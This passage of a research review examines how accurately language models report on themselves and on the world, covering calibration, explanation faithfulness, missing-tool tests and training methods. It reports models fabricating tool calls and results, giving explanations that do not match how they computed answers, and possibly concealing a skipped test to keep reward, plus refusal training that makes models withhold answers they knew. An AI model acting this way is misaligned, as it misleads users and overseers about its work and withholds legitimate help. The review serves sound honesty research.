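| Low | 67.8% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 11% |

The models were right more often when they stated low confidence than high confidence. Yet their explanations helped an observer predict their behaviour far more when confidence was high. Without the explanations, predictions were no better for high-confidence answers than for medium-confidence ones. This counts against the possibility that the explanations seemed more helpful because confident answers come from clear-cut cases, where anyone could guess what the model would do next.

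A more plausible reason is that the models were confident in the rule they were applying. A model may consistently treat a short time in the job as a sign that an employee will leave, and explain that rule clearly and confidently, even though it fits real employees badly. Its explanation of its own reasoning would then be more accurate than its predictions about employees. The choice of tasks contributes to this result, since nobody could know from a brief profile whether a particular employee will leave. Recalling a fact is different because the model either has the fact or doesn't, which may be why confidence was somewhat informative about correctness in the study of conflicting documents.

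The low-confidence result is tentative because only 2% of the predictions concerned low-confidence answers, and pooling 18 models can create a pattern that few of them share. Explanations helped more at high confidence than at medium confidence for all eight Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 models, but results for the small open models were mixed, and the order was reversed for Qwen3 8B.

A model's own explanations had a modest advantage over another model family's, of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. Some explanations were worse than none. Among the ten models for which the study gives a rate, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation in 6% to 15% of cases. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car would kill. It let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into a group of women, citing a principle against taking active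 measures. When the groups were swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

Models sometimes gave different answers when asked the same question again, so a fully faithful explanation would have to mention that the answer could have been different. According to the study, no model's explanation mentioned this. The confidence label carried some information about the explanation's quality, but the models wrote their explanations as if the answer had been certain.

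### Explaining a mistake after seeing the answer

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, recorded a judgement, a confidence rating and a later explanation from the same models. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee asked six models to match each text to its author's age and gender. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal and abstract text, and the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets, so a model that treats formality as a sign of maturity will match them incorrectly. After most sessions, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the model what had led to its choices.

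The table shows how the models did when the prompt didn't mention where the texts came from. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The final column gives the correlation between confidence and correctness across all the matching conditions.

| Model | Matches right | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
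| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy, but its ratings didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Scores also depended heavily on the test format. Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old's text correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but when it had to estimate the age without a list of options, it came close enough in only 26% of trials. A two-option test of self-knowledge would therefore seem easier than an open factual question, regardless of what the model knew about itself.

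DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy, the highest confidence and the most self-critical explanations. A word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, compared with 18 of 96 for Fable 5. Lee concludes that the model that describes the bias most fluently is also the most affected by it.

Those raw counts are weak evidence of which model diagnoses itself more readily, because they don't account for how many mistakes each model had to explain. Lee's accuracy figures imply that DeepSeek V4 made a mistake in at least 97 of its 114 sessions, while Fable 5 made one in at most 20 of its 96. If Fable's 18 mentions of stereotyping all came from those sessions, it mentioned stereotyping in nearly every session where it made a mistake, a higher rate than DeepSeek's.

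Lee also didn't test whether the explanations were true. A model that learns a teenager wrote the formal text can easily infer that it stereotyped formal writing as adult, and so could anyone else who saw its answers. In one of Lee's experiments, adding a sentence about how writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, as one would expect if formality had misled it. The same sentence made no detectable difference to DeepSeek V4's accuracy. DeepSeek's explanation may still be right, since a model can have a bias that one added sentence doesn't correct, but the experiment doesn't support it.

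The correlations are also fragile because they rest on only three texts. A negative value could mean that a model's confidence is misleading in general, or just that the model misjudged one text that seemed easy. The study is most useful as a design, because it obtains all three measurements from the same model on the same problem. Testing the model on new texts after the reveal, in the same conversation, would show whether its diagnosis changes its next judgement.

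### False premises about the world and about tools

Developers test their models for both kinds of error before release, but usually separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers factual questions in its chapter on honesty, and misrepresented tool results in its alignment assessment. The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers factual hallucinations, false premises and "input hallucinations" under a single heading.

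Input hallucinations come from prompts that ask the model to use a tool it doesn't have, such as a shell or a database, or that refer to a missing attachment. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports that earlier models often made up both the tool call and its result.

The best comparison is between the prompts about missing tools and the questions with a false premise. Both kinds of prompt assume something untrue, which the model should point out. The table gives the share of prompts that each model handled honestly.

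| Model | False premise in a question | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.2% | 89.5% |

Opus 4.6 was far less honest about its tools than about false premises, while the other two models were somewhat more honest about their tools. Results on false premises barely differed between the models, so a general gain in honesty can't explain the improvement on tools. Anthropic may have trained the later models specifically to admit when a tool is missing. A model can therefore be much less honest about itself than about the world while its successor shows the reverse, at least for claims about tools.

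A rough comparison of a missing-tool test with a hard set of factual questions shows that Opus 4.6 fabricated more about itself than about the world. It invented a tool in 74% of the prompts that called for a missing one. It answered about 41% of the factual questions correctly, so it gave false answers to at most about 59%, even if it never abstained. The same comparison is inconclusive for Mythos Preview, which invented a tool in about 15% of prompts. It answered 60% of the factual questions correctly, so its rate of false answers could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

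Prompts that mention a missing attachment allow another comparison, because a made-up summary of a missing file is partly a claim about the world outside the model. Mythos Preview invented content for 6.2% of these prompts, well under half its rate for missing tools. Opus 4.7's rates were close, at 8.2% for missing attachments and 10.5% for missing tools.

The sets of prompts aren't matched for difficulty. The prompt or its list of tools shows what a model can use, but noticing a false premise may require factual knowledge. By that reasoning, the prompts about missing tools should have been easier, which makes Opus 4.6's score more striking.

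Factual behaviour also changes between releases. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A comparison of self and world questions therefore must test both on the same release, and its result may not hold for the next. The figures in the table were several releases old by November 2026, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's latest models.

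### Disclaimers that cover everything

The missing-tool test has a weakness that affects many measures of a model's honesty about itself. If every prompt asks for a tool that is absent, a model could get a perfect score by always denying that it has any tools. To rule this out, the test also needs matching prompts in which the tool is present and the model should use it.

The same applies to a model that answers every question about its workings with a warning that its self-reports are unreliable. Suppose the model in the worked case gave only this warning for all 100 self questions. Its false statements would drop from 30 to 0 and its hallucination rate from 50% to 0%, but it would also lose its 40 right answers. A model that withheld only the answers it would have got wrong would have the same hallucination rate and keep all 40. The blanket disclaimer is abstention without discrimination,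 because it withholds right and wrong answers alike.

In a milder version, the model answers as before but adds the same warning each time. All 30 false claims would then count as errors instead of fabrications. But the user would have no better idea which claims to believe, even if the warning gave the exact share of correct answers, 57%.

It can be useful for a model to express the same doubt about every explanation of its own workings. This can stop a user from believing an invented motive, and it may be the most accurate response when the model has almost no information about its own processing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 would have been better with a warning. But its written reasoning about the square root of 0.64 matched its activations, and a blanket disclaimer would have made that reasoning seem just as doubtful.

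General doubt about self-reports does the most harm on questions the model can easily answer. If a user asks whether an agent ran the tests and its log shows that it didn't, the agent can read the log and answer no without discussing the limits of introspection. A model that doubted its stated reasons but not the contents of its log would at least match its doubt to the kind of question. But it could learn to do that as a general rule about AI systems and still be unable to tell which of its own stated reasons were false.

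## How each kind of accuracy can be trained and checked

A developer needs many questions about a model, with correct answers, to teach it which of its self-reports to doubt. Ordinary training supplies plenty of correct facts about the world but few about the model itself, so it may well correct the model's errors about the world faster than its errors about itself.

### Why ordinary training may correct world claims first

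Many questions about the world have answer keys. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) uses TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with 87,622 questions in its training set alone, each with a reference answer. The same key works for every model and stays correct when a model is retrained. No single key could work for "Would your answer change without the hint?", because the right answer differs between models and can change with every training run.

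Human raters are also less help with questions about the model itself. They can look up a date, but when they read an explanation, they can't see the process that produced the answer. Their ratings can therefore reward an explanation for being clear and plausible, but not for being true. For example, most raters would probably accept Claude's explanation that it carried the 1, even though that isn't how it did the addition. Ratings might also make explanations less accurate, if the accounts people find natural differ from what the model did.

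A model can also draw plausible answers about itself from text about AI in general. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked Qwen3 8B whether removing a hint would change its answer. Before any special training, it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers did change. Answering "no" fits a good assistant, which wouldn't follow a stray hint, but it was often wrong about Qwen.

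These arguments explain why a gap might appear, but they don't measure it, and they don't apply to every question about the model itself. Developers know a model's name, maker and tools, so they can train it directly to answer questions about them, as the makers of the newer Kimi and Qwen models probably did.

The same method can teach a model any description of itself, including one that nobody can check. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of trained denial in 115 models, raises the question of whether training distorts self-reports. A developer's records can show which company trained a model, but not whether the model's denial of consciousness is true. If a model gives the trained answer every time, that shows only that the training worked.

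### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually gives credit only for a right answer. A simple change is to ask for a confidence as well and subtract the Brier penalty. If $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = v - (p - v)^2$$

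A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. A model that is right six times out of ten averages 0.27 if it always states 90%, and 0.36 if it states 60%. More generally, a model whose chance of being right is $q$ gets its highest average reward, $q^2$, by stating $q$. From there, it can raise its average only by becoming more accurate or by learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

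*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but because it has no upper limit, it can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, tries to answer it and states 50% confidence, it earns 0.5 on average for correctness and loses $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, for a total of −0.19. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, it loses nothing and earns 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate failure still earns 0.

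Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward combining correctness with any bounded penalty of this kind favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it substantially and kept accuracy high.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward in a different way. They first tried the remedy that Kalai and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, which is to state in the prompt the penalty for mistakes. They trained Qwen3 4B with prompts instructing it to answer only if it was more than $t$ confident, and varied $t$ at random. But the model's refusals hardly changed with $t$, and it refused too often even when there was no penalty for a mistake.

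They then had the model state a confidence $p$, and let a simple rule withhold the answer whenever $p$ was below $t$. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^p (2v-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2pv - p^2 = v - (p-v)^2$$

The Brier reward is the average score across users at every level of tolerance for mistakes, from those who want a guess to those who want near certainty.

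Wu and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. In the table, calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures discrimination.

| Model | Mathematics: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
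|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3 4B with the Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | – | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

Training made a 4-billion-parameter model better than GPT-5 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in mathematics, though it solved far fewer problems. Its AUROC on factual questions also rose, from 0.561 to 0.704. This is good evidence that some of the improvement carried over to facts, because the training included no factual questions and the model's factual accuracy barely changed.

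The trained model's calibration error on SimpleQA matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Grok 4's is a third lower, so Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the model as on par with both. Matching Gemini isn't much of an achievement either. Only 6% of the trained model's answers were right, yet its average confidence was about 52%, down from about 88%, assuming it was overconfident at every level. Its Brier score on SimpleQA improved from 0.762 to 0.341, but a model that gave the same answers and always stated 6% confidence would have scored about 0.055. Training on mathematics taught the model something about which facts it was likelier to get right, but it still overestimated how many it would get right.

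### What the confidence tracks

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) helps explain this kind of partial transfer. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of the training set.

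Before training, the confidence the models stated in words was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy ($r = 0.04$). After training, the correlation was 0.73. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because the later confidence came from an added output that used the network's activations, not from the model's text.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was following. They measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option, and compared it with the consistency of the model's answers:

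$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly. A model that puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

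After training, Qwen3.5 9B's confidence on medical questions followed its consistency ($r = 0.94$) more closely than its accuracy ($r = 0.81$). On arithmetic, it followed accuracy ($r = 0.99$) more closely than consistency ($r = 0.84$). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas a medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data.

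Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency first-person metacognition, because the model relies on how settled its own answer is. They call the use of accuracy third-person metacognition, because the model learns how accurate it has been on familiar topics, much as an observer could. The first-person signal is the one that carries over to new subjects. So if a model firmly believes something false, training it on other subjects probably won't reveal the error, because a settled mistake produces the same signal as settled knowledge. Justifying the first-person label would still require a comparison with a second model, to show that the signal depends on privileged access.

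Models can also be trained for consistency directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence for each sentence that matches how often their other attempts at the same question agree with it. By this standard, a model that gives the same wrong date in every attempt should state a confidence near 100%, because that accurately reflects how consistent its answers are.

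Their method adds a second layer of self-assessment. After writing a response, the model predicts what share of its confidence ratings were faithful in this sense. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is its prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ is the true share, its self-assessment scores

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When a response is more faithful than the average of the model's attempts at the same question, training multiplies the credit for that advantage by $1 + Z$. Suppose three of a response's four ratings were faithful, a true share of 0.75. If the model predicted 0.75, its credit would double, and if it predicted 0.25, its credit would be multiplied by 1.75. Less faithful responses get no bonus, so a model can't make up for poor ratings by predicting that they are poor.

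The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten. On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, Qwen3 8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84. The same training without the self-assessment bonus raised Llama to 0.77 but lowered Qwen to 0.51. The study's headline gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning is for Qwen, while Llama's gain was about 9%. The bonus did little for factual accuracy, which for Llama was 41% with it and 40% without it.

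### Labels from inside the network

Researchers can use the experiments that expose false explanations of how a model reached its answer as a source of true ones. Li and colleagues did this for three kinds of question.

| Question | How the researchers got the correct answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this feature? | An automated method looked for the description that best predicted when the feature was active |
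| Would the output change if these activations came from another prompt, and to what? | They copied the activations across and recorded the new output |
| Would the answer change if the hint were removed, and to what? | They removed the hint and recorded the new answer |

For the second question, one prompt might be "Paris is the capital of" and the other "Rome is the capital of". If copying the activations for "Rome" at some layer into the first prompt's run changes the output from "France" to "Italy", the correct explanation is that change. The researchers fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of these examples and tested it on new ones.

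They also trained a different model on the same examples, to see whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. Qwen3 8B predicted the exact result of copying activations in 64.0% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen, did so in 54.1%. On predicting the effect of removing a hint, they scored 83.4% and 58.1%. The hint result is the stronger evidence because both models read the same text, whereas the activation task required Llama to interpret another model's activations.

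Without this training, Qwen got only 8.9% of the hint questions exactly right. That probably understates Qwen's ability, because about half of the answers didn't change, and a model that always replied "unchanged" and named its current answer would have scored around 50%. Some of the jump from 8.9% to 83.4% must come from learning the reply format.

Closely related models described Llama 3.1 8B's features about as well as it did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 scored 77.1, while Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, which close relatives share. It is still useful, because a model needs fewer examples to learn to describe features like its own. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3 8B reached between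 24% and 66%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they use "self" loosely. They trained a copy of a model to explain the original, which they kept fixed. The copy's behaviour changes during training, so a perfect score would show that it can explain the original, whereas a user talking to the copy wants to know about the copy itself.

### Introspective coupling

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when a model's behaviour drifts away from its training labels. They trained Qwen3 8B to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", with correct answers taken from its behaviour before training. Their loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms:

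$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

In the first term, $q$ is a question about the model's behaviour, $e$ is the correct explanation, and $p(e \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives that explanation. The second term preserves behaviour by penalising the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities $p_0$ for its answers $y$ to ordinary prompts $x$ and the current probabilities $p$. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence counts.

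The second term reduces drift but doesn't stop it. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the training label for that kind of case is "changes from A to B". After training, the model answers B with and without the hint, so the true explanation is now "unchanged". A model that only memorised its labels would still give the old explanation.

When the old and new explanations differed on test questions, the trained models usually gave the new one. Their explanations matched their current behaviour in 79% of these cases for hints on academic questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories, where the cue was whether the story was in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals, where the cue was the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When they removed the behaviour-preserving term, the models explained their old behaviour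 better than their current behaviour.

They also copied activations between prompts to look for a cause inside the network. Changes that shifted the model's answer also shifted its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term. This suggests that training can lead a model to reuse the computation behind its answer when it explains that answer, which Claude apparently failed to do when explaining its addition.

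The labels don't have to be perfect. In an experiment that regenerated the labels at every step and made some of them wrong at random, coupling appeared if at least 70% matched the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60%. But 70% can't be a general threshold, because Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama when all the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen on only 53% of examples. Using Llama's labels did reduce Qwen's accuracy about itself from 88% to 69%.

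The model could also explain behaviour that it learned at the same time from other data. Guo and colleagues trained it to give particular answers to nonsense questions, without ever asking it to explain those answers. It then explained 90.5% of them correctly. A model that had received the explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions explained these answers no better than chance.

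This goes further than Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning, which also changed the behaviour it was teaching models to predict and produced gains that didn't transfer broadly. But the tasks differ. Each of Guo and colleagues' questions includes the prompt it is about, so a model can simulate its own response, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on one type of cue, and they leave open whether broader training would have the same effect.

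### Confessions and self-consistency

A model that can describe what it did may still not report a skipped test if admitting it would lower its reward. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this by training models to write a separate confession after the main answer, with a reward for honesty that didn't depend on how well the task had gone. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour, but users also need false confessions to be rare, since a model that confessed to everything would miss no cases at all.

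*Split Personality Training* points out that confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. It instead puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that are switched off while the model does its main work. This protects the model's behaviour more firmly than Guo and colleagues' second term. But the reporter is a slightly different model from the one that did the work, so its reports are self-reports only in the loose sense that Li and colleagues use.

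Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue for a more general approach. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. They propose scoring related answers together, with a function $\phi$ that is higher when the answers fit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

For a self-report, $x_1$ could be "Would you change your answer if the hint were removed?" and $x_2$ the original question without the hint. The pair scores 0 if the prediction $y_1$ fits the answer $y_2$, and −1 if it doesn't. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, because the model's own behaviour shows whether the prediction was right. The shortage of answer keys for questions about the model itself is therefore less serious than it seems, at least where a developer can easily re-run the behaviour. Calibration on world questions, which Pres and colleagues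 also count as self-description, still needs an outside source to show which answers were right.

Training can make a model consistent by changing either its description of itself or its behaviour. If the model says it doesn't give way under pushback but then does, training could teach it to say that it gives way or teach it to stand firm. Standing firm would often be better for users, but a higher consistency score doesn't show which change occurred. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model could reach a high score by giving very cautious answers that never contradict one another. They suggest training for helpfulness at the same time, or limiting how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour.

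### Does training one kind improve the other?

Naphade and colleagues argue that work on calibration often confuses a model's knowledge of itself with its judgement of a claim, since a model may give low confidence simply because the claim looks doubtful. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about the circuits that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which let a model answer questions about what it knows without examining its own activations. A model could therefore become better calibrated about dates through a mechanism that doesn't help it explain its decisions.

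The closest thing to a direct test concerns honesty more than knowledge. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that training GPT-4.1 to admit its factual mistakes also made it admit to hidden goals when questioned. When it had no hidden goal, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. The hidden goals were in the model's instructions, so it could read them. The result shows that a model's willingness to admit things can spread from questions about the world to questions about itself, but not that the model became better at working out its own reasons.

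The other evidence of transfer is within one kind of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found transfer from confidence about mathematics to confidence about facts, and Plunkett and colleagues found it from reports about some preferences to reports about others. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on factual calibration and another on explanations of hints, then test both copies on both tasks. A third copy, given the same amount of unrelated training, would show how much of any improvement comes from practice with the format. Until someone runs that experiment, developers have no good reason to assume that progress on one kind of question brings progress on the other.

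### A checking procedure

A developer should therefore keep one test set about the world and another about the model itself, and report accuracy, calibration, discrimination and abstention separately for each, without averaging the two sets of scores into one figure for honesty. Any comparison between them has to meet the conditions for a fair comparison. The world set should include subjects that are absent from the training data, because Yax and colleagues found that confidence follows accuracy less closely there. The self set should include new types of cue and behaviour, not just new questions with the same kind of hint. Blandfort and Pawar set a good example for both sets by choosing their prompts on one part of the data, fixing them, and scoring the rest only once.

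The developer then has to recompute the labels for the self questions after every training run, by running the new model several times with and without each cue. Suppose training changes the correct explanation for 150 of 1,000 test questions. A model that repeats the old explanations perfectly would score 100% on the old labels and 85% on the new ones. A model that describes its current behaviour perfectly would score 85% on the old labels and 100% on the new ones, so scoring with the old labels would rank the less accurate model first. For world questions, the answer key stays the same, but the developer still has to check again which answers the model gets right before scoring its confidence.

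A good score on new labels could still reflect general knowledge about AI systems, so the developer also needs the generic-subject control. Training a second model on the same labels gives a stricter comparison, as when Li and colleagues had Llama explain Qwen. The margin over these controls, not the raw score, is the evidence of self-knowledge. Most of the positive correlations that Blandfort and Pawar first found failed at least one of their controls.

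Finally, the developer has to check that the model hasn't learned to disclaim everything. For questions about the world, Altinisik and colleagues count an abstention as needless if the model answered the same question correctly before training. They used this measure to compare two ways of teaching Gemma 2 9B to abstain. Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions that it previously got wrong. Their own method, VeriFY, teaches it to answer, test the answer with a related question, answer again and abstain if its two answers conflict. The training leaves out the wrong answers in these examples so that the model doesn't learn the mistakes along with the checking.

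| Gemma 2 9B on trivia | Right | Wrong | Needless abstentions | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 0.9% |
| After refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| After VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 11.2% |

Refusal training left the fewest wrong answers, so a developer who looked only at wrong answers would choose it, but it also made the model withhold nearly three times as many answers that it had previously got right.

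The same count works for self questions with two adjustments. The developer should leave out questions where training changed the correct answer, since the model's earlier success doesn't show that it could answer now. Guessing also matters more, because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions about itself right by luck, and declining to repeat a lucky guess isn't a needless refusal. Asking each question several times before training, with different wordings and the options in a different order, would remove many of the lucky guesses.

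As with the missing-tool test, the questions should come in matched pairs. Each pair should include one hint that changed the model's answer and one that didn't, so that a model that always reports following the hint gets half the questions wrong.
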